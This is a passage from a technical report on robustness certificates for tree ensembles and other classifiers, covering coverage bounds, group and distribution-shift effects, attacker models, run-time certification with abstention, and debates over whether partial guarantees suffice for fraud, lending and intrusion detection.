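The single call covers only the certificate. Choosing the label takes another 50, so the full comparison is 51 calls against 2,000. The proxy performs worse as the radius grows because the corrected limit shrinks. At radius 0.75 the limit is below 0.1%, which would require about 1,200 calibration images, and Zargarbashi and colleagues used at most 500. They also tested a fallback that runs the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an image. At radius 0.14 this fallback approved 72.35% of images with an average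 of 829 calls. That is more than the full certificate approves alone, and the certificate does not support the extra approvals.

Conformal risk control works with any model, so a developer could calibrate a forest's vote share against an exact verifier in the same way. But the protection against attacked inputs depends on the added noise, so the forest would need that noise too. A proxy is also less necessary for trees, because computing Andriushchenko and Hein's bound requires checking each leaf only once (32,000 leaves for a model with 500 trees of 64 leaves), and the bound never certifies an input that isn't robust.

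### Average guarantees and individual inputs

A binomial bound is true for at least 95% of samples, but a conformal limit holds on average over calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set may exceed it. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, where the corrected limit is 2.97%, Zargarbashi and colleagues drew 500 calibration sets of 500 images each. The false-approval rate averaged 2.80% with a standard deviation of 0.76 points, so many sets gave a rate above the limit.

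Neither promise extends to a particular kind of input. In the same experiment, 3.8% of the approved ship images lacked a full certificate, compared with 12.4% of the approved deer images. The rate was 10% to 11% for approved images with scores just above the threshold, and 0.1% for the tenth of images with the highest scores. The approval of a deer image scoring just above the threshold therefore deserves much less trust than the average suggests.

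A developer can calibrate or count separately for each group, but small groups give weak bounds. If a sample of 1,000 transactions contains 10 frauds and the verifier certifies all 10, coverage among frauds is at least 74% at 95% confidence. To show that at most 1% of frauds are uncovered, the developer would need 299 frauds, all certified, which would require a random sample of about 30,000 transactions.

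## Which inputs are left out, and can an attacker reach them?

Overall coverage puts a lower limit on coverage within any group, even one the developer never tests separately, but for small groups that limit is often zero.

### What overall coverage guarantees a group

Suppose a group makes up a share q of all inputs, and a share u of all inputs is uncovered. In the worst case for the group, the uncovered inputs all belong to it, so its own uncovered share is u/q, or 100% if u is larger than q. Coverage within the group is therefore at least

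max(0, 1 − u/q).

If 0.2% of card payments are fraudulent and a certificate covers 99% of all payments, the uncovered 1% could include every fraud. If it covers 99.99%, the uncovered 0.01% could include at most 5% of the frauds. The 0.2% rate is realistic, since the test set in *Foe for Fraud* (2025), a study of attacks on card fraud detectors, has 96 frauds among 56,962 payments, or 0.17%.

The table gives the minimum coverage within a group for several levels of overall coverage.

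| Group's share of inputs | 95% overall | 99% overall | 99.9% overall | 99.99% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 95% |

A bank can guarantee coverage among frauds with far fewer samples by testing frauds directly than by raising overall coverage. To show 99.99% overall coverage at 95% confidence, it needs a random sample of about 30,000 payments, all certified, of which only about 60 would be frauds. If it instead takes 59 frauds at random from its records and certifies all of them, it can claim 95% coverage among frauds at the same confidence. That claim applies only to frauds like those in the records, which leave out any fraud that nobody noticed.

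### Why rare classes tend to have less coverage

The formula's worst case may be close to the truth. The map by Calzavara and colleagues shows that unstable inputs lie along the boundaries between labels, and a small region has a lot of boundary for its size.

Suppose two features are uniform between 0 and 1, and a model flags inputs as fraud only in a central square with sides of 0.1, which contains 1% of inputs. At an L-infinity radius of 0.02, the stable flagged inputs form a smaller square with sides of 0.06, so only 36% of flagged inputs are stable. Of the unflagged inputs, 99.0% are stable, and overall coverage is 98.4%. At radius 0.05, no flagged input is stable, but overall coverage is 96%.

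Most of that 96% is legitimate payments that nobody has a reason to attack. A fraudster wants the model to label a fraud as legitimate, so the bank needs to know what share of frauds the model catches and would still catch after any allowed change. Zaro's certified detection rate for network intrusions is this kind of figure, because it counts only malicious flows.

### Measured differences between groups

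*Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) describes a neural network as having "robustness bias" when its decision boundary lies closer to some classes or groups than to others. For decision trees, *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) reports the share of inputs certified, broken down by race and sex. Its certificates cover errors in the training labels, not changes to an input, so the figures show how unequal certification can be but don't measure coverage as defined here.

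The tool runs the learning algorithm once for all the training sets that a given number of wrong labels could have produced, by replacing each proportion with an interval. In the paper's example, a tree decides whom to hire from a test score, and four of the five people with scores above 3 in the training data were hired. If the one rejection may have been a mistake, the true proportion is between 0.8 and 1. The whole interval is above one half, so the tool certifies the prediction "hire" for a new applicant with a score of 7.

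Meyer and colleagues applied the tool to COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They assumed that up to 0.4% of the 4,629 training labels, or about 18, could be wrong. The tool certified 20.6% of test predictions overall, but the share was 50.4% for White women, 38.8% for White men and 0% for Black people.

The same split was best for every group, but it separated the two labels less cleanly for Black people than for White women. When Meyer and colleagues changed labels at random and retrained the tree, more predictions changed for Black people, so the gap is not only due to a weakness of the verifier. The tree had only one split and an accuracy of 64%, and larger models may show smaller gaps. On the Adult Income dataset, with a tree of depth 2, the certified share for Black men was about 5% lower than for other groups.

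The group with the least protection can change with the threat model. When Meyer and colleagues assumed that only the positive labels of Black people could be wrong, the tool certified about half of the predictions in every group at the same 0.4%. When they assumed instead that only the negative labels of White people could be wrong, Black men went from one of the least robust groups to the most robust. A similar shift could occur when the threat model covers changes to inputs. If a lender's threat model allows only the stated income to change, the uncovered applicants are those whose decisions depend on a small difference in income. If it allows only the length of employment to change, the uncovered applicants may be different people.

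A developer has to measure coverage for each group under the threat model in use. Checking more groups takes more inputs per group. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95% in all of 20 groups, the developer needs to test 117 inputs from each group and find that every one is certified, compared with 59 inputs for a single group.

*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022) recommends tree ensembles as a default where "subgroup robustness" matters, meaning how well a model performs across groups. The finding doesn't show that an ensemble's predictions are equally stable for every group.

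### When the inputs change

A shift in the input distribution doesn't change the stable region, but it can lower coverage because fewer inputs may fall in that region. A limit on the drop in coverage can be calculated from two measures of the shift.

The total variation distance between the old and new input distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. The stable region is one such set, so coverage can fall by at most this distance. If coverage was 99% and the distance is 0.05, coverage is still at least 94%.

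The density ratio compares how common each kind of input is under the new distribution and the old one. If no kind of input becomes more than k times as common, the uncovered share grows at most k-fold. For example, if k is 3, an uncovered share of 1% can rise to at most 3%.

The running example tree went through such a change when the range of x₂ narrowed from 0–20 to 4–9, and its coverage at radius 1 fell from 88.5% to 54%. Inputs in the narrower range became four times as common, so the uncovered share could rise from 11.5% to at most 46% under the density ratio bound, and it did rise to 46%. Three quarters of the old inputs lay outside the new range, so the total variation distance is 0.75, which guarantees coverage of only 13.5%.

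In other cases the total variation distance gives the better bound. Suppose fraud rises from 0.2% to 1% of payments, while frauds and legitimate payments each look the same as before. The distance is then at most 0.008, and k is at most 5. If the uncovered share was 1% before the change, the distance limits the new share to 1.8%, and the density ratio limits it to 5%. If the uncovered share was 0.01%, the limits are 0.81% and 0.05%. Both bounds are valid, so the developer can use the smaller one.

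In this example a developer can calculate both quantities, because only the mix of known groups has changed. If the developer also knows the coverage within each group, no bound is needed. With 50% coverage among frauds and 99.9% among legitimate payments, the uncovered share rises from 0.2% to 0.6%.

Usually the inputs themselves change too, and then neither quantity can be known from samples alone. With several continuous features, hardly any two inputs are identical, so a developer can't count how much more common each one has become. Showing that the two distributions differ is easier. If a program can tell old inputs from new ones 60% of the time, when half are old and half are new, the total variation distance is at least 0.2. But a lower limit on the distance can't be used to guarantee coverage. The density ratio has no finite limit if any previously impossible kind of input appears,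 such as applications for a new type of loan.

Estimating coverage again is often more practical. A certificate doesn't require the correct label, so a bank can run the verifier on last week's applications before it knows who will repay. The bank could recalibrate a proxy certificate like that of Zargarbashi and colleagues in the same way, if the inputs are clean. If attackers have already altered some of those inputs, the new estimate describes a mixture of clean and altered inputs.

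Retraining the model, however, changes the stable region, so neither bound applies afterwards. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that fraud patterns drift over time and force detectors to adapt. A bank that retrains its detector every month therefore needs a new coverage estimate every month.

### An attacker who receives a random case

Attackers also change the distribution of inputs, and they may be able to shift it towards inputs without a certificate. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note that an attacker's starting input may be a random draw from the data, or the attacker may choose it or build it from scratch. They surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assume a random draw followed by a small change.

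Coverage is designed for an attacker who receives a random case and can change it by at most r. The probability that this attacker changes the prediction is at most u(r). An example is a dishonest clerk who can slightly alter figures in whichever loan file arrives next.

An applicant who slightly alters the figures on their own form has little control over the starting input, because they can't choose their real finances. But the applicants with a motive to cheat are the ones the model would reject. If the model rejects 20% of applicants and the certificate leaves 1% of all applicants uncovered, up to 5% of the rejected applicants could obtain a different decision. Similarly, if every attack starts from a randomly chosen fraud, what matters is the uncovered share among frauds. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, an overall coverage of 99% doesn't limit that share, because the uncovered 1% could include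 every fraud.

Most attack experiments also start from test inputs, so their success rates give a rough minimum for the share of inputs left uncovered at the radius used. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked random forests and boosted trees on two more network traffic datasets. The models were 99.8% to 99.9% accurate on clean data, but Square Attack reduced their accuracy to between 44% and 49%, averaged over changes of up to 0.3 standard deviations. The attack did not have to produce records that real traffic could generate.

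Half of the flows in those samples were malicious, so an average near 0.5 is hard to interpret. Nearly every malicious flow could have escaped detection while harmless flows were unaffected, or the attack could have turned harmless flows into false alarms without letting any malicious flow through. Results for malicious flows alone would show which happened.

Retraining on attacked examples helped some models and harmed others. On phishing addresses, it raised the boosted trees' average accuracy under Square Attack from 0.372 to 0.755, but lowered the random forest's from 0.769 to 0.720.

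An attacker may not need access to the model. *Foe for Fraud* describes changes computed to fool a logistic regression, a much simpler model. Of 36 test cases altered this way, 34 also fooled a random forest. The forest had caught all 96 frauds in the unaltered data with only five false alarms, so nobody could have predicted the problem from its ordinary accuracy. The 94% success rate is a rough figure because it comes from only 36 cases.

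*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi et al., 2025) reports success rates above 90% against several kinds of model for tabular data, including tree ensembles, with an attack that sees only the predicted label. The attack looks for the smallest change that works, and we can infer little about coverage from a success rate unless it comes with a radius. If an attacker could change every feature by any amount, the success rate would be 100% against any model that gives more than one answer.

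### An attacker with many cases

If a fraction u of cases is uncovered, an attacker who draws n cases independently at random gets at least one uncovered case with probability 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ. The table shows how quickly this probability grows with n.

| Uncovered share | 10 cases | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | 299 |
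| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

At 99% coverage, 69 cases give an attacker an even chance of finding at least one that is uncovered. If the uncovered share is ten times smaller, the attacker needs about ten times as many cases. That may be a serious obstacle for someone using stolen cards, but not for someone who can generate cases by computer. The probability can be lower if the cases resemble each other, because near-copies tend to be covered or uncovered together. Whether or not the cases are independent, the probability is at most n × u, where n is the number of cases and u is the uncovered share.

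An attacker with an input that the certificate doesn't cover must still find a change that fools the model. Some inputs take less effort than others, and the attacker can start with those. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) simulated an attacker who has 100 images and needs to succeed on any ten. Trying the most promising images first took over 70% fewer queries to the model than trying them in random order.

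An attacker can also speed up repeated attacks on the same tree ensemble. In 2024, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, attacked 10,000 inputs from each of ten datasets and found that successful changes tend to involve the same few features. On the digit and web spam datasets, fewer than 10% of the features appeared in more than 5% of the successful attacks. A search limited to the most frequently used features, 17% of the total on average, was about nine times as fast and still succeeded on about 90% of the inputs for which a successful change existed. Random forests took more time to attack than boosted trees.

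Cascioli and colleagues mention scammers who register large numbers of web domains as an example of attackers who need many successes. Some registries screen these domains with a model. If a few features account for most successful attacks, a registry can also use that finding to defend itself, by checking those features against a source the scammer doesn't control.

A defender can also limit the number of attempts. Lunghi and colleagues note that fraudsters have a limited supply of cards and that banks block some of them over time. If the certificate doesn't cover 1% of frauds and a fraudster makes one attempt on each of 50 stolen cards, the chance that at least one attempt isn't covered is 39.5%. With unlimited attempts, it would approach 100%.

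### An attacker who builds the input

Coverage does not limit an attacker who can choose or build the starting input. Suppose the running example tree screens files and +1 means "harmless". An attacker who can give a malicious file any feature values can choose (5, 3), which the tree labels +1. The file then gets past the tree, even though its prediction is certified as stable at radius 1.

Even full coverage would not stop an attacker who can build new inputs. In the earlier one-feature example with a gap between 0.4 and 0.7, a model that switches label at 0.55 has full coverage at any radius below 0.15. If the higher values are malicious, an attacker can get the harmless label by building a malicious input with the value 0.5. The certificates remain true because this input is outside the certified radius of every earlier malicious input.

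*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes small changes to a given clean example as a "toy game", useful for basic research but not a model of real security problems. It adds that in most real settings, attackers don't have to supply naturally occurring data.

Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would only modify a randomly chosen malicious file. A malware author can write any program that does the intended damage, in a vast number of ways. Spammers likewise create their messages and images from scratch.

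Such attackers can exploit a detector's ordinary mistakes as well as its unstable predictions. For example, the EMBER2024 detector misses about 5.5% of malicious files. If an author's variants were like independent draws from the full set of malicious files, at least one of 20 variants would evade detection with probability 68%, even if the author computed no changes against the model. Certifying the files that the detector catches doesn't affect this figure.

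Gilmer and colleagues think imperfect malware detectors are still useful when their features are hard for an attacker to change. Zaro's experiment, which left one family of network attacks out of the training data, comes closer than a certificate to measuring the risk from newly built inputs.

Card fraud falls in between. Lunghi and colleagues write that fraudsters choose the values of their features freely, "without a starting point to modify". Fraudsters also don't need to keep changes small, since investigators look at only a few suspicious payments. But they can't change fixed properties of the card and usually don't know its payment history, which the detector also uses.

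Lunghi and colleagues tested an attack that learns by observing which payments a fraud detector accepts. They trained the detectors on equal numbers of frauds and legitimate payments, and added a rule that rejects extreme values. On simulated payments, their random forest missed 18% of ordinary frauds. When the attacker controlled every feature, an average of 15% of the attacker's payments got through over the first 300 attempts, 37% over 1,000 and 75% over 4,000. On a dataset of real card payments, the forest missed 9% of ordinary frauds, but an average of 87% of the attacker's payments got through over the first 300 attempts.

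Control over the features mattered more than the number of attempts. When the attacker could not control the features that summarise the histories of the card and the payment terminal, average success against the forest on simulated payments rose only from 24% over 300 attempts to 28% over 4,000. This protection depended on the type of model, since a neural network that caught almost the same share of ordinary frauds let through 97% over 4,000 attempts under the same restriction.

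A bank could try to certify against this attacker with a wider threat model, in which the attacker can set every feature except the card and its history to any value. The prediction "fraud" would then be stable only if the detector rejected every possible payment on that card. But the owner of a working card must be able to buy something, and the detector would accept the same payment from a thief. Coverage among frauds would therefore be close to zero for any detector that customers could tolerate.

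Real fraudsters know less than this threat model assumes, but they can still evade detection by imitating genuine payments. Lunghi and colleagues also tested an attacker who sees 1,000 payments, fits a statistical model to the genuine ones and draws new payments from it. On the simulated data, this attacker got 85% of payments past the random forest when it controlled every feature, but at most 26% when it could not control the card and terminal histories.

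## Can each input be checked as it arrives?

If a bank runs a verifier on every application as it arrives, it learns which ones the guarantee covers. It can use the predictions that the verifier certifies, and otherwise abstain and pass the case to staff. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) calls this online certification, as opposed to offline certification of a test set. An online certificate stays valid when the input distribution shifts, and only the abstention rate changes.

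### When the received input is already altered

The verifier can check only the input the bank receives, which an attacker may have altered. Let x be the clean input and x′ the received one, and suppose the attacker moved x by at most r. If the model is stable at radius r around x′, it gives the same label to every input within that radius, including x. The bank therefore knows what the model would have predicted for the clean input.

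In the running example, an L-infinity attacker with radius 1 can change each feature by up to 1. If the bank receives (12, 7), the tree predicts +1 and is stable at radius 1, so the clean input also gets +1. If it receives (10.6, 6), the tree again predicts +1, but the clean input could have been (9.8, 6), which gets −1, so the bank has to abstain.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) uses this argument for neural networks. Its check flags every input that an attacker has altered within the radius to change the predicted label, along with some inputs that nobody has altered. Lorenz and colleagues overstate what a certificate shows when they write that it guarantees the input was not manipulated, because an attacker may well have altered the input without changing the prediction.

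The argument needs an adjustment if the attacker can move a feature in only one direction. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the verifier must then check every input that the attacker could have changed into the received one. Suppose applicants may overstate their income by up to 25%. For a stated income of £50,000, the verifier has to check every income from £40,000 (20% lower) to £50,000.

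### Why the radius doubles

An attacker who can't change an answer may still try to force an abstention. Suppose the model is stable at radius 2r around the clean input x, and the attacker moves x to x′, at most r away. Every input x″ that the verifier considers is within r of x′. By the triangle inequality,

distance(x, x″) ≤ distance(x, x′) + distance(x′, x″) ≤ 2r.

All these inputs therefore have the same label as x, and an exact verifier certifies x′. The share of cases that the model still answers under attack is at least C(2r).

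The share of inputs that still get an answer under attack can't be guaranteed to exceed the share on which the model is stable at 2r. If the model is not stable at 2r around x, some x″ within 2r of x has a different label. The point halfway between them is within r of both, so the model is not stable at r there, whichever label it gives. An attacker can force an abstention by moving x to that point, if that point is a valid input.

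In the running example, suppose inputs are uniformly distributed over the rectangle with x₁ from 0 to 20 and x₂ from 0 to 12. Against the L-infinity attacker, the uncovered share is u(r) = 46r/240 for r up to 4.

| Radius r | Answered if nobody attacks, C(r) | Still answered under attack, C(2r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.2% | 90.4% |
| 0.5 | 90.4% | 80.8% |
| 1 | 80.8% | 61.7% |
| 2 | 61.7% | 23.3% |

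The curve here is a straight line, so the attacker can at most double the abstentions. The loss is much greater where a curve drops steeply. Horváth and colleagues trained a smoothed stump ensemble on breast-cancer data. If it checked inputs at an L2 radius of 0.25, it would still answer at least 86.1% of them correctly under attack. At a radius of 0.375, that guarantee would fall to 30.7%.

An incomplete verifier could fail on x′ even if the model is stable there. Andriushchenko and Hein's per-tree bound avoids this problem when it certifies x at radius 2r, because every leaf within r of x′ is also within 2r of x. A developer can therefore compute the bound on clean inputs at radius 2r to estimate how many inputs the system will still answer under attack.

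### Classifiers with an "abstain" label

Leino and colleagues build the check into a neural network by adding an output for "abstain". This output measures how close another class's score could come to the predicted class's score within the radius, and the network abstains if the other score could overtake it. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set this way took 0.4 seconds, compared with about ten hours for randomized smoothing.

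The calculation relies on a limit to how fast the scores can change, which trees don't have, because their scores jump. Calzavara and colleagues use their map of the stable region instead, and abstain outside it. For the running example at L-infinity radius 1, the whole classifier fits into three rules:

- Answer +1 if x₂ is at most 4, or if x₁ is above 11 and x₂ is at most 7.
- Answer −1 if x₂ is above 9, or if x₁ is at most 9 and x₂ is above 6.
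- Otherwise abstain.

Leino and colleagues' definition of global robustness at radius r requires certificates at only r/2. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that a check at r/2 stops an attacker from reversing an answer the model would have given on the clean input.

The smaller check doesn't protect inputs on which the model would have abstained. At (9.8, 6) the tree predicts −1 but is unstable at radius 0.5. An attacker with radius 1 can move this input to (10.6, 6), where the tree predicts +1 and is stable at 0.5. The check at radius 1 rejects the altered input, but the check at 0.5 accepts it.

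With the same distribution and an attacker of radius 1, the choice looks like this:

| Radius of the check | Answered if nobody attacks | Predictions an attacker could reverse | Answered whatever the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 19.2% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 90.4% | up to 9.6% | 71.3% |
| 1 | 80.8% | 0% | 61.7% |

### Proofs at run time

The time available for verification depends on the application. A lender can wait several seconds, but a network intrusion detector has to keep up with the traffic. For ordinary ensembles, a developer can run the per-tree bound first, try a slower verifier on the inputs it does not certify, and abstain when time runs out.

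Exact proofs take much less computation for large-spread ensembles, which keep the thresholds of different trees apart. The per-tree bound is exact for these ensembles, and Calzavara and colleagues prove that verifying boosted ones against an L-infinity attacker takes time proportional to the number of nodes. Their algorithm first compares the prediction with the true label, which is unknown at run time, so a deployer would skip that step and test only for stability.

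For L0 and L2 attackers, the problem is NP-hard even for these ensembles, because the attacker has to divide one budget among the trees. Calzavara and colleagues solve it by working through the trees one at a time and recording the most damage possible for each amount of budget spent. With 50 trees of depth 6 and an attacker who can change three features, this takes on the order of 10,000 steps. For L2 attackers, the program first has to convert distances to whole numbers. If it rounds the distances down and the budget up, it may reject some stable inputs, but it never misses an attack.

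### Warnings without proofs

Other run-time methods look for signs of an attack. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) observe in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* that an ensemble has far more possible combinations of leaves than training examples. For example, a model with eight trees of depth at most 5, trained on about 20,600 housing records, had 385,214 possible combinations. They suspected that adversarial examples reach unusual combinations.

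The OC-score compares the leaves that a new input reaches with those reached by correctly classified training inputs with the same predicted label. If the closest match shares 38 of 50 leaves, the score is 12. The model abstains when the score exceeds a threshold. The average time to compute the score ranged from 0.002 to 0.97 milliseconds per input across eight datasets.

In nearly all tests, the OC-score caught more adversarial examples than four other methods did while answering the same share of ordinary inputs. One of those methods flags low-confidence predictions. It worked well on the smallest changes that flip a label, since these barely cross the decision boundary, but got worse as the changes grew. On a speech dataset, the models were more confident about the most heavily altered inputs than about unaltered ones.

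*Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, presents Iceman, a tool for intrusion detectors that does most of its computation in advance. Iceman runs a verifier around each training and validation example, collects the regions where the label flips, and stores them as intervals for each feature. When a new flow arrives, Iceman adds up the importance of the features whose values fall inside the intervals and compares the total with a threshold. It can then mark a "harmless" label as a likely missed attack, or an alarm as likely false.

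Preparing the regions took 33 to 155 minutes, after which Iceman was 5 to 115 times as fast as the OC-score. On four datasets where half the test inputs were adversarial, Iceman labelled 98% to 100% of inputs correctly. The OC-score was within about a percentage point of Iceman on two of the datasets, but labelled only 50% and 56% of inputs correctly on the other two.

A low Iceman score doesn't prove that an input is stable, because the tool stores only the regions around examples it has already processed. A high score doesn't prove instability either, because the input may lie outside every stored region. For example, if both features lie between 1 and 2 in one region and between 8 and 9 in another, the input (1.5, 8.5) matches a stored interval for each feature but lies in neither region.

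| Method | Result for one input | Time per input | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped stable region | Proof or abstention | Search through the map | Feasible only for very small forests |
| Per-tree bound | Proof or abstention | One pass through the leaves | None |
| Large-spread verifier, L-infinity | Proof or abstention | One pass through the nodes | Special training |
| OC-score | Warning | 0.002–0.97 ms | Choice of threshold |
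| Iceman | Warning | 5–115 times as fast as OC-score | 33–155 minutes, choice of threshold |

The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues fall in between, since they limit the average rate of false approvals but prove nothing about any individual input.

The thresholds are a weak point of both warning methods. Devos and colleagues say that choosing one may be difficult in practice. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tuned Iceman's threshold for the best detection performance in their experiments, and it ranged from 0.024 to 0.4997 across the four datasets. A deployer facing unknown attacks has no examples of them to tune on. The attacks in both studies aimed only to flip the label. An attacker who knows about the score could look for a change that flips the label without pushing the score past the threshold.

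Tramèr gives another reason for caution. He proves that one could use a detector that withstands attacks at radius r to build a classifier that withstands attacks at r/2, though the classifier might be too slow to run in practice. The results reported for 12 of 14 published detectors, mostly tested on images, would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

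### Who handles the abstentions?

Lorenz and colleagues express the average cost per input as the cost of running the model plus the abstention rate times the cost of the fallback. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications a day and each review takes ten minutes. If the model abstains on 9.6% of applications, the rate in the running example at radius 0.5, staff need about 160 hours a day for reviews. If attackers could alter every application, the abstention rate would double to 19.2%, and reviews would take 320 hours a day.

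An attacker who can submit new inputs has an easier way to overload the staff. The tree abstains on (10, 6.5) at every radius, so 5,000 fake applications with these values would add more than 800 hours of work. If the bank approves cases that staff can't reach in time, an attacker can get approved by forcing abstentions. If it rejects or delays those cases, honest applicants awaiting review suffer.

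Lorenz and colleagues show that an attacker can also prepare such an overload during training. They added 1% more images to the training data of a digit classifier, each with a small white patch in the corner and a random label. The network couldn't learn a stable answer for images with the patch. At an L-infinity radius of 0.02, the verifier certified 97.2% of ordinary test images but only 33.8% of those with the patch. A developer who certified only ordinary images would not notice the problem. The experiments used neural networks, so how well the attack works on trees is unknown.

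Most abstentions are on honest applications that lie near the boundary. If 10 of the bank's 10,000 applications are attacks and the model abstains on all 10, the attacks make up about 1% of the cases under review, so staff can't treat an abstention as evidence of fraud.

Abstaining also withholds some correct predictions. On the diabetes dataset, an online check at radius 0.05 would send about a third of test inputs to review even though Andriushchenko and Hein's ordinary boosted trees classified them correctly. For their robustly trained trees, the share would be about 8%, so robust training also reduces the review workload.

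### Certified but wrong

The online check tests whether the model gives the received input the same label it would have given the clean one. If the clean input's label was wrong, the certificate doesn't help, and an attacker can even use the check to avoid a review. Suppose +1 means "genuine" and the tree wrongly gives this label to a fraud at (10.5, 6). At radius 1 the tree abstains, and staff might discover the fraud. If the fraudster raises x₁ to 11.5, the tree is stable at +1 and the fraud passes without a review.

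New kinds of attack pose a similar problem. At radius 0.2, Zaro certified detection for at least 99.8% of the sampled flows from known attacks, with both the random forest and XGBoost. When he left port scans (probes for open network services) out of the training data, the forest detected 48.1% of them on average and XGBoost 9.7%. The forest's rate was above 80% in two training runs and below 26% in the other three. Zaro didn't test whether the missed flows were stable, but an online check would let any stable ones through with a valid certificate for the label "harmless".

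Flagging uncertain predictions did not solve this. Zaro retrained both models to distinguish the known kinds of attack and to raise an alarm whenever they predicted "harmless" with low confidence. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, average detection of unseen attack families rose by 12.5 percentage points to 52.7% for XGBoost but fell by 9.2 points to 67.0% for the forest. An isolation forest, which is trained only on harmless traffic and flags anything unusual, detected 10.5%.

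## Is a partial guarantee enough for high-stakes decisions?

Safety engineers usually set a limit on how often a system may fail, rather than requiring that it never fail, and ask for evidence that it stays within that limit. The argument for partial guarantees is that people can treat classifiers the same way.

### The case for a bounded failure rate

Zhao argues for probabilistic robustness on the grounds that, without an attacker, worst-case tests are often unnecessary and it is enough to keep the risk of a flipped prediction below an acceptable threshold. Engineers already work this way. For flight control software, which runs continuously, they count failures per unit of time. For a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, they use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when triggered. A credit model also works on demand, one application at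 a time.

Zhao adds that safety belongs to the whole system, including its backups and the people who oversee it. A model with imperfect coverage can therefore be part of an acceptable system. The probability that an attack leads to a wrong decision on a given case is at most

P(someone attacks the case) × P(the case is uncovered, given an attack) × P(review misses the attack).

If these three factors are 1%, 10% and 20%, their product is 0.02%, or 2 cases in 10,000. A deployer can estimate the second factor with a verifier and the third by testing staff on altered files, but the first is mostly guesswork.

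Zhao measures robustness to random noise and leaves malicious settings to worst-case analysis, but the same reasoning works with coverage, which is stricter. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and Zhao mentions two principles that guide regulators. ALARP requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", and GALE requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.

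### Does a certificate make a model more secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates do not yet provide security and may even harm it. Their three complaints concern what a certificate reveals, how deployers can choose a method, and what users expect.

An attacked input can have a certificate just as a clean one can, so the operator can't tell whether a certified input is clean or the result of a successful attack. Cullen and colleagues call this "detection without distinction". They add that ordinary defences are meant to make attacks harder, while a certificate only measures the distance to the nearest input with another label.

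If an input is certified, no attack within the radius can change its label. A bank that checks each input for a certificate therefore doesn't need to know whether a certified input was attacked within that radius.

A certificate can also make attacks harder if the bank acts on it. In the running example, the tree labels the input (9.8, 6) as −1. If the bank only records the certificate, an attacker can get +1 by raising x₁ by just over 0.2. If the bank accepts only predictions that are stable at an L-infinity radius of 1, the attacker has to raise x₁ past 11, a change of just over 1.2. For any model, requiring stability at radius r adds at least r to the shortest successful attack, in L-infinity or L2 distance. This is because a straight line from the clean input to a certified input with another label has to cross a change of label and then continue for at least r.

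Cullen and colleagues conclude that current certificates provide reliable, actionable information only when an input lacks one. A per-input check uses this information when it sends uncertified cases to staff.

Certificates can also help attackers avoid wasted searches by showing where no successful change exists. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. A lender can follow that advice, but an applicant who normally gets an answer in seconds and now waits three days can still guess that the decision wasn't certified.

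Their complaint about choosing a method is harder to dismiss. Papers seldom compare the memory, time and hardware that different methods need. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, compares success rates and running times in a shared environment but leaves out randomized smoothing and methods based on Lipschitz bounds. Most tests use the same few image datasets. A radius of 2 also means little on its own, since all the other inputs in a dataset might lie within that distance, or none might.

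A certificate may also measure distance differently from the attacker. Cullen and colleagues calculate how much protection remains in that case. With d features, an L2 certificate at radius r guarantees an L-infinity radius of only r/√d. For 100 features and an L2 radius of 1, that is 0.1.

A deployer of a tree ensemble can run several verifiers on the same model and inputs, then compare the share of inputs each certifies and the time it takes. Sound verifiers can't contradict each other, so the one that certifies more inputs in the available time is better. Most verifiers also accept a separate interval for each feature, so the deployer can state the threat model in units such as pounds and years. These tests don't help the deployer compare published results, which mostly use different models, data and radii, or judge how far a real applicant would misreport their details.

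The third complaint is that people who hear "guaranteed" may stop looking for other weaknesses, and a small organisation may find that recording certificates is enough to satisfy its auditors. Cullen and colleagues call this security theatre. They grant that an incomplete improvement is still an improvement, but think that overconfidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. They compare this to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data, where companies have an incentive to be vague and use the guarantee as advertising.

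Publishing the fraction of inputs that a certificate doesn't cover is a partial remedy, because readers then know there are exceptions. It can also mislead them, because they may assume the exceptions are spread evenly across all kinds of cases. Whether a certificate is just for show depends mostly on whether anyone makes a different decision because of it.

### A lender's costs

All the figures in this example are invented.

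| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Applications per month | 10,000 |
| Approved on their true figures | 8,000 |
| Coverage among these approvals | 96.25% |
| Coverage among the 2,000 rejections | 90% |
| Rejected applicants who alter their figures, by at most r | 100 |
| Loss on each wrongly approved loan | £5,000 |
| Cost of a review | £20 |
| Altered applications that reviewers miss | 20% |
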